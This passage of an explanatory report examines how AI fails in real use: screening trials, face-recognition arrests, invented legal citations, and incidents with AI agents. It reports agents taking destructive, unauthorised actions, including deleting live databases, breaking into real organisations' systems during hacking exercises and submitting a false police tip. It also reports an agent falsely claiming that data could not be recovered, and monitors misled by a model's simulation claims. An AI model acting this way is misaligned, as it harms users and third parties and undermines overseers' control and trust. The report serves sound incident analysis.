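| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82 could easily be due to chance, since the counts are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than a second reader, and the result supports that.

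The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. If the standard group had about 65 more cancers that nobody had found yet, standard reading caught only about 62% of that group's cancers, and the benefit of AI is larger than it appears in the table. But if the 65 extra cancers in the AI group would never have caused symptoms, AI support caught 273 of the other 355, or 77%, only three percentage points more than standard reading, and 65 women had treatment they did not need.

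An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), favours the first reading, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds will provide better evidence, because the standard group should catch up if AI support finds cancers earlier.

Several design choices made the trial's result more trustworthy than Epic's original figures. It compared radiologists with and without AI support, so it measured how well they performed when using the AI, including any tendency to follow its wrong advice. Symptoms and later tests revealed the interval cancers, whereas Epic had dated sepsis by the doctors' response to it. The researchers also checked for harm during the trial. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1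 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was enough to show that detection had not fallen.

The software's score was also used only to decide whether a second radiologist would read an examination. At least one radiologist read every examination, so a low score alone could not send a woman home. That protection was necessary because some cancers receive lower scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on Norwegian mammograms, the version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the Swedish rules, only one radiologist would have read the other 13%. The software also gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which the original readers had not caught. In the Thai clinics, by contrast, a rejected photograph meant another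 journey for the patient, and an Epic alert added work for staff but gave no guidance on what to do next.

Other hospitals cannot assume they will get the same results. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The software has also changed since then. In Norway, a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but did no better on interval cancers. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology AI company, told the news agency PTI that image quality varies enormously between a leading hospital in Mumbai and a district hospital in rural Bihar, according to Telegraph India. India also has no national screening programme like Sweden's, so a hospital there would have to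 test the software on its own machines and decide who should read the scans the software flags.

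## Wrongful arrests, invented citations and wrong official advice

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist read every examination, whatever the software's score. Police and courts have similar formal safeguards. Many police policies treat a face recognition match only as a lead, and lawyers have a duty to check the cases they cite. When people skip these checks, police can jail someone because of an uncertain match, and lawyers can cite invented precedents to a judge.

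### Searching a database of millions

A face recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. At a passport gate, it compares a traveller with one stored photograph. In a criminal investigation, it may compare a photograph of an unknown person with every face in a large database. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that two different people score above the threshold for a match. A search against N people other than the culprit then produces on average

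N × f

false candidates. A false match rate of one in a million sounds tiny, but against ten million faces it produces about ten false candidates. The chance of at least one is over 99.99%. If there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, and the system always finds culprits who are, then an average search returns half a correct candidate and ten wrong ones. Fewer than one candidate in 20 is the culprit.

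The best algorithms have false match rates far below one in a million on good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests them regularly. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that, in results from September 2026, NIST compared algorithms at a setting where 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database return a false candidate. With 12 million faces in the database, that is a false match rate of roughly one in four billion per comparison.

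Investigators can also search without a threshold, a use that NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) distinguishes from automatic identification. The system then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores, so every candidate is wrong if the culprit is not in the database. The top candidate may be the closest lookalike among millions of people, so looking at the two faces again is a weak check. Stronger evidence has to come from something other than the face, such as a bank record that shows where the person was.

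### Good photographs and poor ones

Face recognition accuracy depends heavily on the photograph. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* gives NIST's 2026 results for a leading algorithm from Idemia Public Security. The table shows how often the algorithm failed to find someone who was in the database.

| Comparison | Searches that missed the person |
|---|---|
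| Mugshot with mugshots | 0.05% |
| Visa photograph with border photographs | 0.13% |
| Webcam picture with mugshots | 0.55% |
| Visa photograph with kiosk pictures | 4.74% |
| Profile picture with mugshots | 7.50% |

The miss rate for profile pictures is 150 times the rate for mugshots, and the mugshot rate also depends on the setting. The article also gives a miss rate of 1.11% for a search of 12 million people when false candidates are limited to 0.1% of searches.

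None of these comparisons uses a still from a shop's ceiling camera, which would often be of lower quality. NIST warned in 2020 that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes older one-to-one tests in which 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate on carefully posed photographs, but none reached 99% on unposed ones.

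These figures measure misses rather than the false matches that lead to wrongful arrests. The two are connected, because when the system misses a culprit who is in the database, an innocent person tops the list.

### What police did after the match

On 14 July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away, suspected her of a series of bank thefts. She spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dropped all eight charges on 24 December. She lost her home and her car, and is suing for $10 million.

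A woman had used fake identity cards in the thefts. Police ran the photograph on one card through Clearview AI's software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, the lawsuit alleges that the detective sought a warrant with no other evidence against her. No bank witness had identified her, and she says she had never been to North Dakota. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* adds that Lipps has a neck tattoo and the woman in the bank footage did not.

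Fargo's police chief at the time later admitted that officers had misunderstood the search, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026). They believed that the software had analysed the bank's security footage, but it had analysed only the photograph on the card. The chief also said that a person whose picture is on a fake card did not necessarily use it. The software may therefore have made no error, and the card may have carried a picture of Lipps. In that case a more accurate algorithm would not have helped her, but checking her bank records, which placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, would have. In March 2026 the city acknowledged errors in the investigation, although police deny wrongdoing in the lawsuit, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

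Police and vendors reply that a match is meant only as a lead. The Lipps case offers some support for this. One department treated the match as an identification and had Lipps arrested. According to the lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but did not seek charges, because nothing corroborated it.

But a written policy does not guarantee that anyone makes the check. In Florence, Kentucky, police rules also allow face recognition only as a source of leads. According to Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit, a detective there relied on a match alone to identify him as a cheque fraud suspect. Police arrested Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the case go ahead in November 2026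 and ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI conclusion. The judge also refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from personal liability, which gives officers a reason to follow the policy.

In Reno, Nevada, a police officer explained away evidence against a facial recognition match, much as people with automation bias did in experiments. A casino's system had matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name, but the officer suggested that someone at the licensing agency might have helped him obtain it. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a detective later compared Killinger with video of the banned man and saw that they were different people.

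The casino's security director said about 10% of alerts were false, while a former guard said the figure was closer to 50%. The guard also described a false match with a score of at least 99.7%. Such a score measures how alike two pictures look to the algorithm, not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on how many people the system has searched and whether the right one is among them.

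### Invented precedents

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had persisted instead of correcting the record. Searching for the case names in a legal database would have shown within minutes that the decisions were invented.

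The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. In some entries, nobody confirmed that AI was used. The database omits invented citations that nobody noticed.

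The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the database as it stood in October. Of 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts often issued only a warning. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000. The largest was about $110,000. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI when they corrected their filing.

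The legal profession responds that lawyers must verify whatever they file, whichever tool produced it. That duty rightly makes lawyers responsible for the missing check, but it covers well under half of the American cases. People without a lawyer often do not know that a chatbot can invent a precedent, and many cannot afford a commercial legal database. Free tools can now fill part of this gap. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several from the non-profit Free Law Project.

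Judges and their staff have also put invented citations in court orders. In October 2026, an appeals court removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case after a clerk using AI had introduced a nonexistent decision and made-up legislative text into an order. The judge called the errors clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted citing two nonexistent cases in an order. The opposing side and the judge can catch a false citation in a lawyer's brief before the court rules, but a judge's order takes effect at once.

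### Do newer models invent fewer cases?

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often models give false legal citations, which court records cannot show. They gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the free version of ChatGPT at some time between late 2023 and late 2025, then checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false in the oldest models. The rate fell to 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1.

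The rate per citation understates the risk for a whole document, because each citation adds another chance of error, as each step does in a long task. If errors were independent, a brief with 15 citations would have a 17% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 64% chance at GPT-5.1's. The true figures are probably lower, because false citations tend to cluster in the same documents. But newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

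More recent evidence suggests that invented citations are becoming rarer. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports a November 2026 analysis in which researchers repeated old tests on 20 models. The newest ones almost never invented an academic source. Legal citations may be harder to get right, but Charlotin's count of cases has also fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

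Part of the decline may be temporary, because Charlotin may not yet have found all of the latest cases. The type of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites an appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to detect than invented cases, because someone has to read the case, not just check that it exists. Fewer recorded cases could therefore mean that there are fewer errors or that more of them go unnoticed.

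AI can help with this reading but can't yet replace it. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, to find them. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall, but just 53% of the wrong page references. Its overall score implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong.

### Legal research tools sold as reliable

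Several companies sell research tools that they promise will protect lawyers from invented cases. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its product avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

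Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims at Stanford with 202 legal questions they had registered publicly in advance. They graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it refused the question or gave no proper source.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
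|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low in large part because it left so many answers incomplete. About 45% of its complete answers were hallucinated.

Retrieval makes it likely that a cited case exists, but the model can still misdescribe it. In one answer, Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. In another test, when asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI returned a working link to a real case that a different judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer who checks only that the link opens will miss them.

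These products have changed since 2024. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three newer legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms. When they gave an answer, their accuracy was 78% to 81%. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the tools got 74% to 78%, while lawyers working without AI got 69%. The lawyers' score is a fairer baseline for AI than a perfect researcher. But companies were allowed to withdraw their products before publication, which may have removed weak results, and none of the three tools from the Stanford study took part. In April 2026, a federal appeals court considered errors in a brief by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, and warned that the risk of such errors remains even with tools from trusted companies.

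### Chatbots on official websites

When a chatbot appears on the website of the body that sets or explains the rules, users have good reason to treat its answers as official. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found it telling users that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three. The city kept the chatbot online with a warning that its answers might be wrong.

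The Markup's questioning showed that the errors were serious, but not how common they were. The city could have measured the error rate before launch by asking the chatbot several hundred questions whose answers its lawyers knew. A warning leaves checking the answers to business owners, who are asking the city because they do not know the law.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

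The chatbot's reply included a link to the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website more than another. It also rejected what it took to be a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case is weak evidence about language models, because the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release and the ruling does not establish what technology the chatbot used. But the ruling gives companies a financial reason to test their chatbots' answers against their own policies.

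### Harm counts without a count of uses

At least 16 people are known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a face recognition match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy. The true number of searches is unknown, so the rate of wrongful arrests can only be illustrated with hypothetical totals. If police had run a million searches, there would have been one wrongful arrest per 62,500 searches. If 10,000 of those searches had led to an arrest, one in 625 arrests would have been wrong. The count of 16 is a minimum because some defendants may never learn that a match led to their arrest. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says that police sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes.

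*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, tried to estimate how common documented AI hallucinations are among court cases. It divided about 40 million American cases filed since 2023 by the 955 hallucination cases then in Charlotin's database, and got one per 41,000. But most of the 40 million may not have involved AI. If AI had drafted documents in 1% of them, the rate among those would be about one in 420, not counting false citations that nobody caught.

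Scientific papers allow a better count of invented citations, because researchers can check every reference in a large collection instead of waiting for someone to complain. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a review of 21.6 million citations in 500,000 papers, which found fake references in one paper out of 435 in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023. The rate rose even as the newest models improved, perhaps because more authors now use AI and some use older models. Courts could similarly check every citation in a random sample of filings. For a comparable count, police forces would need to log every search, including unsuccessful ones, and record what other evidence they had before each arrest.

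## Incidents with AI agents in live computer systems

An AI agent's mistake can do damage before anyone has read its output, whereas a person can check a chatbot's wrong advice before acting on it. The extent of the damage depends on what the agent can access and on whether someone notices in time to undo the action.

### A deleted database and a false report about the backup

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app by giving plain-English instructions to an agent from the company Replit. According to SaaStr, after nine days of this work the agent queried the database, got empty results, and then ran commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had already declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had given it eleven warnings in capital letters.

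Replit used a single database for development and live data, so a command that might have been harmless in a test destroyed real records. Lemkin had assumed that the preview version of the app had its own database. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit's system had no way to enforce one.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back the change. This was false, and he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also reports that the agent could not access the documentation about backups. An ordinary hallucination would explain the message equally well. Either way, a user who believed the message might have given up on recoverable data.

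Replit responded by giving each app separate development and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. An agent that ignores a freeze can then damage only the development copy. However, Replit's documentation warns that publishing an update that changes the database can still cause data loss without careful planning. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything, though SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze.

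### Nine seconds in April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

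The agent deleted the volume using an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed the deletion of live data. The volume held the company's live database and its backups. A single request to Railway, which hosted the data, deleted everything in nine seconds.

Nobody had time to intervene. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

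When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its safety rules. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the language model wrote it afterwards and a question that implies fault encourages an apology. The rule the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent would have had to infer from the rule's purpose that the deletion was banned too.

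Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points:

- **Tokens.** Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Railway says it also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that its website did not make the choice obvious.
- **Backups.** Crane believed that the recent backups had gone. Railway says that it keeps separate disaster backups off-site and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on its website.

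Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so he overestimated the permanent loss. But for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and his customers had to work without their data in the meantime.

Both accounts agree that Railway carried out the agent's request immediately. Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing the volume if a person had deleted it through the website, but the agent used a different route that had no delay. The agent's guess was poor judgement, but it became a business emergency because the token had broad permissions and the deletion was immediate.

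### Security exercises that reached the real internet

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. On 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. In September, it disclosed a fourth and published a detailed assessment.

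The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the security safeguards in Anthropic's released products, as is normal for such tests.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | What ended it |
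|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found login details that led to the real internet | Published malicious code in a public software library; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a company's database | The library removed the code within an hour; the session later timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | Broke into neighbouring systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
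| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded and changed user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outside system and read one person's information | It reached its limit on text |

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. In September it changed its mind and said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now blames the models' biased reading of the evidence and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

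The main evidence comes from experiments on the transcripts. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results from its run, each in isolation, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. The model could read the evidence correctly but did not do so during the task.

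The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the code by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

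Opus 4.7 had written that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, the model acted against the company's system 69% of the time, and 67% of the time after researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* describes this kind of error as mistaking ability for permission.

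Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came after the reminder. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction given only at the start might have had little effect by the end.

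The internal research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When researchers replayed the moment at which it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, about half of such runs would still be going after 120 actions:

(1 − 0.055)¹² ≈ 0.51

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, some runs might never stop. Instructions that allowed the model to end a broken exercise without penalty helped much more. With them, it ended the exercise every time within four turns of losing its target.

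These replays have weaknesses. They start from transcripts that may already contain harmful actions, which could make further harmful actions more likely, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic was also studying its own products, though it has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

### Was the model or the set-up at fault?

Several outsiders put more of the blame on the set-up. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, draws the same lesson from the incidents as from an earlier incident at OpenAI, which he had called mainly a failure of containment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the test environment gave the model false information and the model treated it as true. Anthropic agrees that none of the four incidents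 would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

But the set-up cannot explain why stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. A misconfiguration also cannot explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and that the model took unauthorised actions there too.

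The incidents also look like failures to generalise from test to live conditions. In a properly sealed exercise, a model can reach only systems that are part of the exercise, so treating any reachable system as permitted works well. On the open internet, the same shortcut leads to attacks on third parties. This explanation fits both Opus models, which treated outside systems as part of the exercise. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model's actions hardly depended on whether the evidence pointed to a simulation. Anthropic searched its training data and could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning.

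Anthropic's testing also failed to generalise. Before releasing its models, the company had never tested them on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Good results on ordinary exercises were therefore weak evidence of how the models would behave in this one.

The number of incidents is a poor guide to the risk. Six of the affected runs were among the 141,006 in the July review, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run that could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. A more useful rate would be based only on runs in which the connection was open and the model could not solve the exercise legitimately.

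### A false tip and other actions on ordinary websites

On 9 October, Anthropic reported less serious incidents from its evaluations and internal use, some on US government agencies' websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. One model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculations. Another reached data that a local government normally charges for. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

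Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. In the tip, it claimed to remember seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The same text would have been harmless on a practice page, so the incident was partly a failure to distinguish test from live conditions. Anthropic also made that failure likely by sending the model to random live pages with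 permission to fill in forms.

Clearer instructions did not always help. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it predicted that one more confirmation page would follow.

Anthropic and the police disagree about how much the tip mattered. The company says all these incidents had minimal real-world impact. The tip never reached investigators because the police website marked it as spam, a safeguard that belonged to the city rather than Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US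 govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Written instructions failed to prevent either deletion, and their effect weakened within a few turns in Anthropic's replays. Crane argues that limits should therefore be built into the systems an agent uses. An agent cannot delete data with a token that lacks delete permission, even if it reasons badly.

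Choosing a narrower token is not enough to set such limits. The ordinary tokens that Railway describes limit where someone can act, but not what they can do there. A token for managing the web addresses of PocketOS's live system might therefore have allowed the deletion even if it had worked only in that system. Crane wants tokens to be limited by type of operation as well. The agent also used a token that nobody had meant to give it, so a company has to check every password and token in the files that an agent can read. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin, after his own incident, advised users to be completely sure what data an agent can touch.

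A second safeguard is to make actions reversible. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, including those requested by software. Crane noticed his loss within minutes, so this delay would have let him cancel the deletion. The delay would not have helped with the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic took more than two months to find. Delays and backups also cannot recover personal data that a model has already copied.

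Both deletions show that backups can work even when an agent ignores its instructions. They also show why a company should practise restoring data from backups. Lemkin nearly accepted a false statement that recovery was impossible, and Crane did not know that usable copies existed. Each would have learned from a rehearsal what they could recover and how long it would take.

Crane also wants a person to approve every destructive action through a channel that the agent cannot use, such as a text message. This would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, since he had never asked the agent to delete anything. But users may stop reading approval requests if nearly all of them are for harmless actions. Asking only about irreversible actions would keep requests rare enough that users might still read them.

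After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This should prevent similar incidents during evaluations, but it also makes the evaluations less realistic. Anthropic built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate on the real internet may be higher or lower than 30%.

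Anthropic also built monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. When it tested its new measures on the incidents in the October report, they stopped every one. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the result resembles a model's score on its training data. Even stopping all of 20 new and varied incidents would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the situation as one too.

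## Incident databases, surveys and expert reviews

PocketOS's data loss became public because its founder wrote about it. Many failures never become public, and accounts of the rest are scattered across news sites, court records and company blogs. Incident databases gather these accounts, while surveys collect organisations' own reports of what has gone wrong. Both cover far more kinds of AI than a crash record or a hospital trial does, but they provide little evidence of how often a given system fails.

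### How cases enter the databases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also search the news. The database's numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses an automated monitor instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as "incidents", which caused actual harm, or "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.

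The OECD monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. This ratio doesn't measure a difference in harm, because the OECD total includes hazards and may count an event again when an article about it appears more than four days afterward.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, categorized the 148 cases that the AI Incident Database added from May to July, and did the same for the 109 cases from the previous three months. The categories differ slightly between the two periods.

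| Type of case | February to April | May to July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political fakes and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 9 | 11 |
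| Policing and other official decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Gambling, pricing and employment | 3 | 5 |

About half of the cases from May to July concern scams, political fakes, sexual images or misuse of someone's identity. In most of these, the AI did what its user wanted, so they provide little evidence about systems that fail when conditions change. Since 2023, according to Time, cases involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving driverless vehicles, face recognition and content moderation combined.

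### Why a count is not a rate

The number of cases in a database is roughly

uses × harms per use × share of harms reported × share of reports collected

The total number of reported harms does not show whether AI use, harm per use or the share of harms reported has changed. If AI use triples, harm per use halves and journalists report twice the share of harms, the total triples even though each use has become safer.

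AI use has grown. The Office for National Statistics found that the share of British businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. A firm that asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as one that asks thousands a day, so this share doesn't measure how much businesses use AI. The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of all AI news and finds that this share has fallen, but it would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' profits.

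The editors' choices affect the totals too. Fourteen of the 25 political cases from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton had searched its local news for older cases. Cases involving physical systems more than doubled between the two periods, but at least 13 of the 18 in the second period happened before May, two of them in 2023. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

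Near misses are especially likely to go unreported. In one case in the database, a sepsis alert reportedly led to an order for fluids that were potentially unsuitable for a dialysis patient, before a clinician stepped in. Hospital staff may catch many such errors without any journalist hearing of them.

The databases are more useful for showing that a kind of failure exists. In November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on its first day of service after swerving to avoid a large oncoming vehicle. Few people outside Japan would have heard about the crash without the databases.

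### What organisations report

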